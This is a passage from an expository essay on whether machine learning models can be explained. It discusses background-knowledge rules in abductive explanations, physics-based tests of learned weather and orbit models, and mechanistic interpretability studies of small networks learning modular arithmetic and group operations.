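Cooper and Amgoud's remedy is to compare how many possible rows each explanation covers. For the second model, "not a husband" covers everyone who has never married and married people who aren't husbands, so they keep it and discard "never married". In the bank example, "has a job" also guarantees approval, and it covers more applicants than "has no guarantor". The remedy takes more computation because the solver has to search both for counterexamples to an explanation and for other explanations that cover more.

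An explanation that takes known facts into account can still include features that the model ignores. For example, "husband" and "married man" may describe exactly the same people in the data. Cooper and Amgoud's strictest version of such explanations keeps one of the two descriptions without specifying which, so it may keep the one the model doesn't use.

### What the background facts contribute

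These explanations fit Hempel's model of explanation, since the prediction follows logically from the known facts, the cited values and the machine learning model's formula. "Every husband is married" is a general premise, like the law about expanding metal in the jar example. But while that law is part of the reason the lid loosens, the fact about husbands only reduces the number of cases the explanation must cover. It does not explain why the machine learning model associates marriage with a high income, or why husbands might earn more.

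The weak form of reading 2 comes closest to describing this, because a contrastive explanation must not propose a person who contradicts what people know. But none of the four readings of the background-knowledge condition fits exactly. The knowledge is also about people, although the explanation is of a model's output.

A shorter explanation doesn't necessarily rest on fewer assumptions. The explanation of the prediction about the husband no longer includes "this man is married", but it depends on "every husband is married". One such rule can shorten the explanations of thousands of predictions. This resembles unification in the sense of reducing the number of premises, but the rule doesn't provide a theory of income that would connect those predictions.

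Readers can supply the missing premise about husbands, as they do with the sugar in the tea, but they could hardly guess one of 1,964 mined rules. Yu and colleagues therefore wrote a procedure that lists the rules an explanation depends on. It removes one rule at a time, checks whether the explanation still guarantees the prediction, and keeps only the necessary rules. A user who doubts one of those rules has a reason to reject the explanation.

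### False rules and models that break them

*Leveraging Association Rules for Better Predictions and Better Explanations* (Audemard, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how much an explanation can depend on a rule. Three decision trees vote on whether an applicant should get a loan. One abductive explanation of an approval is that the applicant is between 26 and 60 and earns more than $50,000. If the computer has found a rule that everyone in this age group earns more than $50,000, and the user trusts it, the explanation shrinks to "between 26 and 60". A 40-year-old who earned $20,000 might take this to mean that they would get a loan, but the trees would refuse them.

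Some constraints are safe because they follow from what the columns mean. For example, anyone over 60 is also over 25. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* (2024) deals with trees whose conditions depend on one another. Rules mined from data are riskier because small error rates add up. If each of 1,964 rules failed for 1% of new people, the average person would violate nearly 20 of them, though a few unusual people might account for most of the failures.

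Cooper and Amgoud consider the extreme case in which the only possible rows are those in a sample. Suppose a model classifies animals as mammals or non-mammals, and the sample doesn't include a platypus. The explanation for a mouse might be that it feeds its young on milk, and the explanation for an eagle that it lays eggs. A platypus does both, so the two explanations guarantee opposite answers for it.

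Testing rules on held-back data can reveal patterns that arose by chance in a small sample, but not rules that hold only because of how people collected the data. For example, every recorded applicant without a guarantor may have a job and savings because the bank's staff send the others home before recording them. Recognizing this requires someone who knows where the records came from, just as doctors could explain the asthma rule from their knowledge of hospital care.

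A person who breaks a rule may get no meaningful explanation. Suppose a man's record lists him as both separated and a husband. The rules allow no one to have both values, so together the values count as guaranteeing a high income and also a low one. Yu and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the person whose prediction is being explained fits the known facts. Audemard and colleagues discarded people who broke any of the rules used to shorten explanations, so their results don't cover people whom the rules describe wrongly. For the remaining people, using up to 100,000 rules shortened the explanations of random forests (large sets of voting trees) by 0% to over 96%, depending on the dataset.

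The income models don't predict marital status, so they can't break the rule that husbands are married. They can only give odd outputs for rows that break it, and the explanations ignore those outputs. This doesn't harm a husband whose record is correct. But an engineer who wants to know what the model computes loses some evidence, and a clerk's typing error can still produce a row that breaks the rule and that the model has to classify.

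When a model breaks a rule about the prediction itself, Audemard and colleagues change the model. In the loan example, one mined rule is that anyone with a permanent job and an income above $50,000 gets a loan. All three trees refuse a 25-year-old who meets both conditions, although a 33-year-old with the same job and income gets one. Audemard and colleagues rewrite the trees so that the younger applicant gets the loan. On real data, rewriting slightly improved the predictions of random forests for 12 of 13 datasets, but it made some forests much larger. One grew from about 12,600 nodes to 398,000.

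The improvement suggests that the rules were often right where the forests were wrong. But if the bank had already used the original trees to refuse the 25-year-old a loan, the rewritten trees couldn't explain the refusal, because they would have approved the loan. An auditor who saw only the rewritten trees would miss a clear sign of age discrimination.

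## Orbit and weather predictors tested against physics

Researchers can check the behaviour of a network that predicts orbits or weather against physicists' equations for planets and the atmosphere. There is no equation for who earns more than $50,000, so the constraints on an income model have to come from data or from the meanings of words. Even with equations, it is hard to say what a successful check proves, because a network's behaviour can match a law that the network doesn't use.

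### A forecast written as an argument

Beisbart asks whether someone who learns from a network that a thunderstorm is coming also learns why. The main example is a set of networks that Weyn and colleagues trained in 2021. These networks receive two recent readings of four quantities across the globe, such as the temperature two metres above the ground, and some facts about terrain and sunlight. They predict the same four quantities for the next two time steps. Weyn and colleagues used almost no knowledge of meteorology, yet the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading physics-based model.

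Beisbart writes such a forecast as an argument:

- (i) At time t₀, the quantities X have the values x.
- (d) At a later time t, the quantities Y depend on X at t₀ as the network's function f specifies.
- (r) So at time t, the quantities Y have the values y.

A very simple forecasting model might calculate tomorrow's temperature as 0.8 times today's, plus 3 degrees. If today's temperature is 10 degrees, the formula gives 11 for tomorrow. That deduction is valid and the forecast may well be right, but it doesn't explain what in the weather would make tomorrow slightly warmer.

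Premise (d) is the problem. It isn't a known law of nature or an obvious consequence of one, and it doesn't name a cause or describe a mechanism. It doesn't unify much either, since a network that forecasts the weather has no known use for other fluids. Every network fits the form "input, function, output", but Beisbart considers this likeness too superficial to unify anything. In Kitcher's terms, the pattern has almost no stringency, because it allows any function.

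A physics-based simulation is also an argument from today's weather to tomorrow's, but its programmers know more about the premises. They start from the Navier–Stokes equations, which apply Newton's second law to fluids. In a simple form:

ρ × a = −∇p + μ∇²u + ρg

Here ρ is the density of the fluid, a its acceleration, p the pressure, μ the viscosity, u the velocity and g the acceleration due to gravity. The left side is mass times acceleration for a small volume of air, and the right side is the sum of the forces from pressure, friction and gravity. The same equations describe water in a pipe and air passing over a wing, so the argument contains a law and belongs to a pattern with many other uses. No meteorologist can follow all the calculations in a simulation, but meteorologists know that it contains these laws.

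Beisbart allows that premise (d) might break down into several assumptions, one of which is a law, but a scientist who has only trained and run the network can't tell whether it does. A long record of correct forecasts reduces link uncertainty by showing that f tracks the weather, but it leaves open whether f contains anything that would explain the weather.

Even if a weather network contained an explanation of a thunderstorm, the explanation would include a great deal that is irrelevant to the storm, because the network outputs a long list of numbers and the storm is a pattern in only some of them. The exception is a network that outputs only the label "thunderstorm".

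Success across an extremely broad range of cases would be better evidence, since a network could hardly achieve it without being sensitive to the relevant laws or causes. Beisbart thinks the range of cases that present networks handle is too narrow for this inference, but researchers can widen it by testing networks on weather that has never occurred.

### Disturbing a network's atmosphere

In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) tested Pangu-Weather, a network trained on weather from 1979 to 2017, against physics. They held an average atmosphere steady, added a disturbance in one region and watched how it spread. They expected an immediate response across the globe, because nothing in the training ruled that out.

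One of their tests concerned geostrophic balance. Air starts to flow towards low pressure, but the Earth's rotation turns it aside until, outside the tropics, it blows along the lines of equal pressure. Meteorologists often measure pressure by the height Z at which it falls to a certain value. The balanced wind speed is then

wind speed = (g / f꜀) × slope of Z

where g is again the acceleration due to gravity and f꜀ measures the effect of the Earth's rotation, about 0.0001 per second at 45 degrees north. If Z drops by 100 metres over 1,000 kilometres, the wind should blow at about 10 metres per second.

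Hakim and Masanam gave Pangu-Weather a height field with a dent 100 metres deep over the North Pacific and left the wind unchanged. After one hour, air was flowing into the dent at about 5 metres per second. After three hours, it was moving at up to 10 metres per second and had turned clockwise. After six hours, it blew almost parallel to the lines of equal height, and the dent was only 58 metres deep. Theory predicts the same sequence on about the same timescale. Each of the three results came from a separately trained version of the model with its own time step, so the agreement with theory does not depend on one set of weights.

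The other tests also gave realistic results. Steady heating near the equator produced the expected waves, and a disturbance in the Pacific jet stream grew into storms. Small areas of low pressure became Atlantic hurricanes only if they were deep enough at the start, and never when Hakim and Masanam removed all the water vapour. They concluded that the network had encoded realistic physics, but they compared its results only with earlier research and did not run the same experiments on a physics-based model.

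Closer measurements have found flaws in learned weather models. *On some limitations of data-driven weather forecasting models* (2023) found that the storm in Pangu-Weather's forecast of Hurricane Lee was too shallow, noisy and unrealistic. *Assessing the ability of a stretched-grid deep-learning weather prediction model* (2026) found that a learned model's winds departed more from geostrophic balance as it forecast further ahead. The departure in a physics-based model stayed small and steady because its equations constrain every step.

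Diggikar, Halem and Raman (2026), in *An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency*, tested whether correcting one quantity in a weather model also improves the others. Differences in temperature create differences in pressure, which drive the wind, so correcting the temperatures in a model that follows these relations should also improve its winds. They let four networks run freely for 30 days, until their forecasts had drifted far from the real weather. For the next 30 days, they overwrote one quantity with its true values every six hours. By their measure, the quantities they had left alone improved by 52.2% in Prithvi WxC, 46.2% in Aurora, 42.6% in FourCastNet and 20.5% in GraphCast. GraphCast became unstable when they supplied true temperatures at all 37 levels of the atmosphere, and it recovered only when they left out the top 11.

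Networks also handle very small errors differently from physics-based models. In the atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow fast and spread to larger scales (the butterfly effect). In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) compared four learned models with a physics-based one, using forecasts from a single day in June 2021. The learned models reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. Three of them, which contained no physical equations, had realistic amounts of energy at each scale but didn't transfer energy correctly from small scales to large ones. The fourth, NeuralGCM, which uses physical equations for the large-scale flow, transferred it correctly.

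In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks to run backwards, from today's weather to yesterday's. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing smooth out differences in the air, so running the physical equations backwards magnifies every small error until the calculation breaks down. Yet one network's reconstructions were useful up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for forecasts.

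Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute both oddities to training data that leave out small, fast processes. A network trained on such data learns how these processes affect large weather systems on average, but not how quickly they amplify errors. Results from two versions of Pangu-Weather support this explanation. In the version with 24-hour steps, small disturbances grew slowly and forecasts were useful for 9.3 days. With one-hour steps, the disturbances grew much more like they do in a physics-based model, but forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days. So a network may forecast better because it behaves less like the full equations.

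Physics also enters these networks through their training data. Most of them learn from reanalyses, records of past weather that meteorologists produce by combining observations with a physics-based model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) notes that the networks usually get their starting conditions from such models too, and that they can do worse than physics-based models on record-breaking extremes. Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) found a similar limit in *AIMIP Phase 1*, a comparison of climate simulations. Learned models reproduced the climate since 1979 as well as a conventional model did, but their predictions diverged for conditions outside their training data.

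A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one. If the winds a network predicts drift out of balance where the equations would keep them balanced, f differs from the equations. If the winds stay balanced, the network may be using some version of the law, or it may have learned many separate patterns that agree with the law in the cases tested. These experiments can show that a network is consistent with physics, which is the weak form of reading 2, but they don't break premise (d) down into assumptions that could explain the weather.

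### Newton's law from a network built on Newton's mechanics

*Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* (2019) introduced a method that starts with a network whose parts correspond to quantities in mechanics. In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues applied it to NASA's records of 31 bodies: the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. They trained the network on 30 years of positions at half-hour intervals and kept the last three years to check it.

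A graph network represents things as nodes and the relations between them as edges. Here each body is a node and each of the 465 pairs of bodies has an edge. For every pair, a small neural network called the edge function takes the displacement between the two bodies and produces a vector e. The acceleration of body i is then

aᵢ = (sum of the vectors e that act on body i) / vᵢ

where vᵢ is an adjustable number that belongs to the body and stays the same throughout. Newton's second law has the same form, with e as the force and v as the mass.

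Lemos and colleagues built in a good deal of physics before training:

- Bodies act on one another in pairs, and the effects add up.
- Acceleration is the total effect divided by a fixed number for each body (Newton's second law).
- The effect of one body on another is equal and opposite to the reverse effect (Newton's third law).
- Only relative positions matter, so the laws are the same everywhere.
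- Direction in space doesn't matter, which the network learned from randomly rotated data.
- Distances enter as logarithms and directions as angles, which makes it easier to handle both moons and outer planets.

They left out the masses and the way force depends on distance. To find the latter, they applied symbolic regression to the edge function. Symbolic regression searches for a short formula that reproduces a set of numbers. Given the pairs (1, 1), (2, 0.25) and (4, 0.0625), for example, it should find 1/r². The program tested more than a hundred million formulas made from addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and scored each by how much accuracy it gained for its extra complexity. The best one was Newton's law of gravitation:

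F = −G × M₁ × M₂ × r / |r|³

Here r is the displacement between the bodies and |r| is its length, so the force weakens with the square of the distance.

The network's estimates of the masses were off by 9.1% on average. When Lemos and colleagues replaced the edge function with the formula and refitted the masses, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits better than the network, whose predictions became inaccurate after several months.

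Symbolic regression connects a network to background knowledge, which a description of its weights can't do. Once the edge function has the form of Newton's law, it fits the Newtonian argument pattern that also explains falling balls and tides. The account is also largely faithful to the network, because the design forces it to calculate accelerations from the edge function. But if the formula predicts orbits better than the network, the two can't be identical. Newton's law explains why the network's predictions are roughly right, but explaining why they stray after several months requires looking at how the edge function differs from the law.

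Beisbart summarizes this work as "explanation in, explanation out", meaning that scientists can say the network contains the explanation of the orbits only because they used explanatory knowledge to build it. Beisbart adds that a person has to interpret certain numbers in the network as forces, since the regression showed only that they match Newtonian forces. Lemos and colleagues agree that they needed the built-in physics, and argue that nobody can discover a theory without some assumptions.

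The verdict is slightly too harsh, because the method was given laws of mechanics and produced a law of gravitation. Newton's second and third laws are compatible with a force that weakens with the cube of the distance, so the inverse square had to come from the data. The verdict is right about the built-in laws, because a network that has to obey the third law can't provide evidence for it.

Building in physics helps meet the background-knowledge condition because it gives the network's parts a known meaning from the start, so the formula can be connected to something already understood. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) tried to use less built-in physics. It put no restriction on the form of the equations, and its network described motion under gravity by two internal numbers. Researchers identified these as combinations of the distance r and its rate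 of change by fitting them to quantities they already knew.

### A transformer that predicts orbits but not forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict each planet's next position. They did not build Newton's laws into the model. For a single step, its average squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of guessing the planet would stay put.

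Kepler could also predict the planets very accurately, from the geometry of their orbits. Newton's laws allowed people to do more, such as calculate the force on a planet. To find out whether the transformer had gone beyond Kepler, Vafa and colleagues developed the inductive bias probe, which tests how a network generalises from a little new information. It works as follows:

1. They specify the facts that determine a planet's motion in Newtonian mechanics: the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Together these are the state.
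2. They create 100 small datasets. Each contains 100 examples, labelled with numbers that a simple random formula calculates from the state.
3. They fine-tune a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset, which means training it a little further on the new task.
4. All 100 copies make predictions for the same new examples.
5. For each pair of new examples, they measure how similar the copies' predictions are.
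6. They repeat the procedure with a reference learner that receives the state directly, and check whether the transformer treats the same pairs as similar.

In the orbit experiment, the similarity of two examples x₁ and x₂ is

similarity = −average over the copies of (prediction for x₁ − prediction for x₂)²

Suppose two planets have taken different routes but are now in the same state, with the same mass, position and velocity, and orbit identical suns. A learner that relied on the state would predict the same number for both, whichever dataset it had learned from. But the transformer often made different predictions for orbits with very similar states, and similar predictions for orbits with very different ones.

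Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer on 1% of the true force vectors in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They also fine-tuned it to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, took five random samples of 1,000 predictions, and searched for a formula that fitted each sample. The true formula is m₁m₂/r².

| Sample | Formula for the force (up to a constant factor) |
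|---|---|
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas leave out distance, and none includes both masses. The same search recovered Newton's law from the reference learner's predictions in all five samples. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it constructed a different law for each sample.

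According to the paper's appendix, the five samples were drawn at random from the same set of predictions, so a single function produced all of them. The five formulas probably differ because no short formula fits this function and the search found a different poor fit each time. The search still failed to find Newton's law, but its results don't show that the network switches between laws.

### Two positions or a hundred

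In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attributed the failure to three assumptions missing from the transformer. These assumptions are weaker than those of Lemos and colleagues, and none of them is about forces.

The missing assumption about space is that nearby positions are similar. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each about two million kilometres wide. The transformer treated every interval as a separate word, so at the start of training it represented neighbouring intervals as no more alike than distant ones. Liu and colleagues tested what it had learned with a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates a quantity from a network's internal numbers. The probe's score, R², is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for useless ones. For position, the trained transformer scored only about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy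 clouds. Using fewer intervals helped, and so did giving the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

With ordinary numbers, the predictions were unstable. Each prediction became part of the input for the next, so small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues solved this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs.

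The assumption about time is that only the recent past matters. In Newtonian mechanics, two successive positions are enough to calculate the next one if the time step Δt is short:

next ≈ 2 × now − previous − (GM/r³) × now × Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. Liu and colleagues used GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2. With those values, if a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), the formula gives its next position as (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

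Liu and colleagues therefore varied how many past positions the network received. With two positions, a linear probe could recover the force from the network's internal numbers with an R² of about 0.999. The size and orientation of the planet's elliptical orbit were harder to recover, with an R² of about 0.9. With 100 positions the results reversed, to about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. They call the two-position network Newtonian and the 100-position network Keplerian, because they think the Keplerian one fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues along it.

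The Keplerian network made better predictions because a curve through 100 points is less sensitive to noise than a calculation from two. As with Pangu-Weather, the less accurate version behaved more like the physical equations. Engineers who select networks only by accuracy will therefore tend to discard the one easier to connect to Newton's theory.

Liu and colleagues still relied on some knowledge of physics. They chose two positions because they knew that Newton's equations require two, and they had to know about forces to look for them with a probe. They acknowledge that probing requires researchers to know in advance what they are looking for. But they relied on much less prior knowledge than Lemos and colleagues did, because the idea that the future depends on the recent past applies to many processes besides gravity.

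A probe shows that a quantity is easy to read from a network, but Beisbart also requires the network to use it. This matters here because the quantities are closely related. Given the mass of the sun, a planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and its position alone determines the force per unit of mass. Both networks must therefore have enough information to work out the ellipse and the force, and scores of 0.9 are little evidence that a network lacks information about either. The scores are consistent with one network using a Newtonian method and the other a Keplerian one, but they don't rule out other methods.

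### Whether an ellipse-fitting network counts as explained

Liu and colleagues say that true scientific understanding requires the governing mechanism. This suggests that if the Keplerian network does fit ellipses, it has missed the explanation. That is reasonable as a claim about planets, because Kepler's ellipses describe where planets go, and Newton's laws explain the ellipses along with much else.

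"It fitted an ellipse to the last 100 positions and continued along it" would be a good explanation of why the network predicted a certain position. Astronomers have known about elliptical orbits for four centuries, and fitting curves to data is routine in every science, so the explanation meets the background-knowledge condition, which doesn't require the deepest theory of the subject. It also covers all the network's predictions with a single pattern and, if true, is faithful. An explanation in terms of forces would be false of this network, even though it would sound more scientific.

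The answer is incomplete because an ellipse fixes a planet's path but not its speed along it. Kepler described the speed with his second law, under which a line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. A complete account of the network would have to include how the network gets the timing right.

The transformer of Vafa and colleagues is harder to judge, because all the evidence against it concerns new tasks. Their probe was designed to test how a network learns, rather than what it computes when it predicts orbits. A network could use a law for its original task and still fail to apply it to another after 100 examples. In a smaller experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025 the positions of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were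 poor. Their training texts certainly included Newton's law, so a system can have access to a law and fail to use it when nobody says that it applies.

The force test also asked for something that predicting orbits doesn't require. A planet's own mass cancels out of its acceleration:

a = F/m = (GMm/r²)/m = GM/r²

The path of a light planet therefore reveals almost nothing about its mass, as Lemos and colleagues found when they tried to estimate the masses of small moons. A transformer that calculated every acceleration correctly would still need another source for the mass to predict the force, whereas the reference learner received the mass as part of the state. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two labelled points from each test system in the training data. Their test on our solar system is more informative, because they rescaled the forces for each planet so that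 its mass no longer mattered, and the predictions were still poor. The results were also poor for pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the search returned m₁/eʳ.

The transformer therefore probably has no law of gravitation in a form it can easily reuse. Its training didn't require one, because the simulated planets didn't affect one another, so every path was an exact ellipse and Kepler's geometry was enough. Vafa and colleagues saw something similar in networks that had learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When they fine-tuned one to reconstruct the board, it often got some of the pieces wrong but produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one, which suggests it had kept little beyond what its original training task required.

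Recovering a law from a network's outputs doesn't prove that the network uses it. The reference learner in the force test looked up the two most similar examples it had seen and contained no formula for gravity, yet symbolic regression extracted Newton's law from its predictions. Lemos and colleagues have better evidence because they applied the regression to a part of their network that determines its predictions.

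Researchers could get comparable evidence for Liu and colleagues' short-memory network by changing the internal numbers from which the probe reads the force. In the circular orbit example, doubling the force should move the next predicted position from x = 0.98 to x = 0.94. If the prediction doesn't change, the network doesn't use those numbers as a force, even if a probe can read the force from them accurately.

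## Small networks that learn modular arithmetic

A meeting that starts at 10 o'clock and lasts three hours ends at 1. Mathematicians write this as (10 + 3) mod 12 = 1, where "mod 12" means the remainder after dividing by 12. Researchers train small networks to work out (a + b) mod n for any two whole numbers a and b from 0 to n − 1.

Nobody needs a network to do modular arithmetic or learns anything about addition from one, so the only thing to explain is the model. Researchers know the mathematics of the task completely and can test a network on every possible input. They can also change a network's internal numbers and check whether its answers change as the explanation implies, an experiment that was missing for the orbit networks.

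### Adding angles on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer does modular addition by placing the numbers around a circle and adding their angles. Each number a becomes the coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is the angle between one number and the next. On a clock face, w is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees, with coordinates (0.5, −0.87), and 3 is at 90 degrees, with coordinates (0, 1).

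The network has only the coordinates to work with, but two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

cos(wa + wb) = cos(wa) × cos(wb) − sin(wa) × sin(wb) = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.87) × 1 = 0.87

sin(wa + wb) = sin(wa) × cos(wb) + cos(wa) × sin(wb) = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30 degrees, which is the position of 1. The network then gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)) and picks the highest. The right answer scores 1 and its neighbours, 0 and 2, score 0.87, which is a narrow margin.

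Trained networks increase the right answer's lead by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. On a second clock face, the step from one number to the next might be 150 degrees. The right answer would score 1 on both faces, for a total of 2. Its neighbours would score 0.87 on the first face and −0.87 on the second, for a total of 0. The highest-scoring wrong answers would now be 3 and 11, each with a total of 1. A circle's frequency is the number of times the numbers go round it, here 1 for the first face and 5 for the second.

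Nanda and colleagues confirmed this account by inspecting the weights and by deleting chosen frequencies from the computation. The account also helped them explain grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early but only much later, and suddenly, starts to answer new ones correctly. They found that three gradual phases underlie the sudden change: the network memorises the examples, forms a circuit (a part of the network that carries out a particular computation) that adds angles, and then loses the memorised part.

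This explanation easily meets the background-knowledge condition, because the network's scores follow from its weights and long-established trigonometry. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the idea more simply, as representing numbers by rotations and then combining the rotations. Nobody knew whether other networks would do the same. Universality is the hypothesis that separately trained networks arrive at the same internal solutions to similar tasks.

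### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a small change to the network produced a different algorithm. They called the method above the clock. It requires multiplying coordinates, which a transformer can do with attention, the component that adjusts how much each input counts. They trained two networks on sums mod 59, one with ordinary attention and one with fixed attention. The network with fixed attention used what they called the pizza algorithm.

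A pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but it takes the point halfway between a and b. For 10 and 3 on the clock face, this is (0.25, 0.07), which lies in the direction of 15 degrees, half the angle of the right answer. The midpoints of all other pairs that add up to 1, such as 11 and 2, lie on the same line through the centre. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find which slice of the pizza the midpoint is in. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that a pizza simply adds the two sets of coordinates, whereas a clock has to multiply them. The two algorithms give slightly different scores:

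clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza algorithm unreliable when a and b are nearly opposite. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. The network has to use other circles to make up for this.

In one test of the difference, Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the pizza network. The pizza formula then accounted for 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. The pizza network got 32.8% of sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three, while the clock network got every sum right with three.

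As the researchers varied attention strength and network width, the learned algorithm switched sharply from one to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and some used neither algorithm. If universality means that every network ends up with the same circuit, these results refute it for one of the simplest tasks anyone has studied.

### Matrices or cosets

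Earlier the same year, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, had looked for a common account in a different way, by treating addition as one of a large family of tasks based on groups. A group is, roughly, a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them into a third, such that every combination can be undone. The numbers from 0 to n − 1 form a group under addition mod n. The 120 ways of reordering five cards form another, in which combining two reorderings means doing one after the other.

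Mathematicians can represent the members of a group by matrices, which are square tables of numbers, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined member. Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks use this fact:

1. The network looks up the matrices for a and b.
2. It multiplies them, which gives the matrix for the combination ab.
3. For each possible answer c, it multiplies the result by the matrix that undoes c and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The total is highest when c is ab, because undoing c then leaves everything where it started.

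For addition mod n, the matrices are rotations and the total in step 3 is 2 × cos(w(a + b − c)), which is twice the clock score. The clock therefore follows from a theorem that covers every finite group, much as Kepler's laws follow from Newton's. In Kitcher's terms, this is one argument pattern with blanks for the group and its matrices.

To test the proposal, Chughtai and colleagues trained a network to combine reorderings of five cards. The group of these reorderings has six basic sets of matrices, apart from a trivial one, and the network's scores matched two of them. These two accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and discarding the rest of the variation reduced the network's loss, a measure of its errors, by 70%. The sets a network learned, and the order in which it learned them, varied between training runs. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality holds only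 in a weak form, in which networks share principles but not particular circuits.

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with the same kind of network and came to a different conclusion. They found cosets, but no sign that the network multiplied matrices, except for a trivial set whose only entries are 1 and −1. The reorderings that leave card 5 where it is form a smaller group inside the full one. Its cosets divide all 120 reorderings into five equal sets, according to where card 5 ends up.

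One of their examples is a unit that checks whether card 5 ends up at the front after two reorderings. It adds one number from each row of this table:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first reordering moves card 5 here | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| The second reordering brings the card from here to the front | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If the places match, card 5 ends up at the front and the numbers sum to zero. If the first reordering moves card 5 to place 4 and the second brings the card in place 2 to the front, the sum is 4, and the unit lowers the score of every answer with card 5 at the front. The units in these networks apply ReLU, which turns negative sums into zero, so this unit outputs zero when the sum is negative. Other units with the signs reversed detect those cases. With five cards and five places, 25 such checks are enough to identify any reordering.

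Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on this task. In 126 of them, deleting the units that did not follow cosets had no effect on accuracy. Reversing the signs in one row of the table, but not the other, reduced accuracy to zero, as it should if the numbers have to cancel. When they replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which doesn't discard negative sums, the average loss became about five million times smaller. The matrix account gives no reason to expect this improvement.

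They also explained why the matrix account had looked so convincing. They proved that the number of cosets that ab and c share rises and falls with the diagonal total in step 3, so a network that counts cosets produces scores that look like the result of multiplying matrices. Similarly, the outputs of Vafa and colleagues' reference learner fitted Newton's law although it contained no formula for gravity. Here the misleading formula seemed more plausible because it came from a respected branch of mathematics, but that didn't make it a more faithful description of how the network worked.

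### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, argued that both groups of researchers had described part of the same structure. With four cards, for example, each reordering corresponds to a way of turning or reflecting a tetrahedron so that its four corners change places, and a matrix describes each of these movements. If the number a unit receives depends only on where one corner lands, the unit's response depends on entries of the matrices, as Chughtai and colleagues had noticed. The unit also responds identically to all reorderings that send that corner to the same place, as Stander and colleagues had observed in terms of cosets.

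With five cards, the corners are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. Wu and colleagues call such a set of points a ρ-set and proved that any function with both of the earlier properties must come from one.

Wu and colleagues' account also explains why networks learn one of the basic sets of matrices for five cards much more often than another of the same size. The smallest ρ-set has five points for the one learned more often and ten for the other. A circuit needs a unit for every pair of points, so the first takes 25 units and the second takes 100.

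To test explanations more strictly than before, Wu and colleagues turned them into proofs about how often a network is right. A program does this in four steps:

1. It uses the explanation to build an idealised network that follows it exactly.
2. It calculates by how much the right answer leads in the idealised network.
3. It calculates how much of that lead the real network could lose by deviating from the idealised one.
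4. It counts the inputs for which the lead is larger than the possible loss. The real network must be right on all of these.

If the right answer leads by 5 points in the idealised network and the deviations can reduce that lead by at most 2, it must still lead in the real one. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the deviations in step 3 would be too large.

Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of reorderings gives a perfect guarantee but requires no explanation, so Wu and colleagues give an explanation credit only if it makes the proof faster. Their explanation does, because the idealised network treats all pairs alike and the program needs to run it on only one pair.

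Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on shuffles of five cards. Their proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for checking every pair of inputs. The proofs guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, but guaranteed nothing for about half. In many of the failures, the explanation didn't fit the network, for example because some of the pairs of points had no unit. Their proofs based on the coset account guaranteed 0% for every network.

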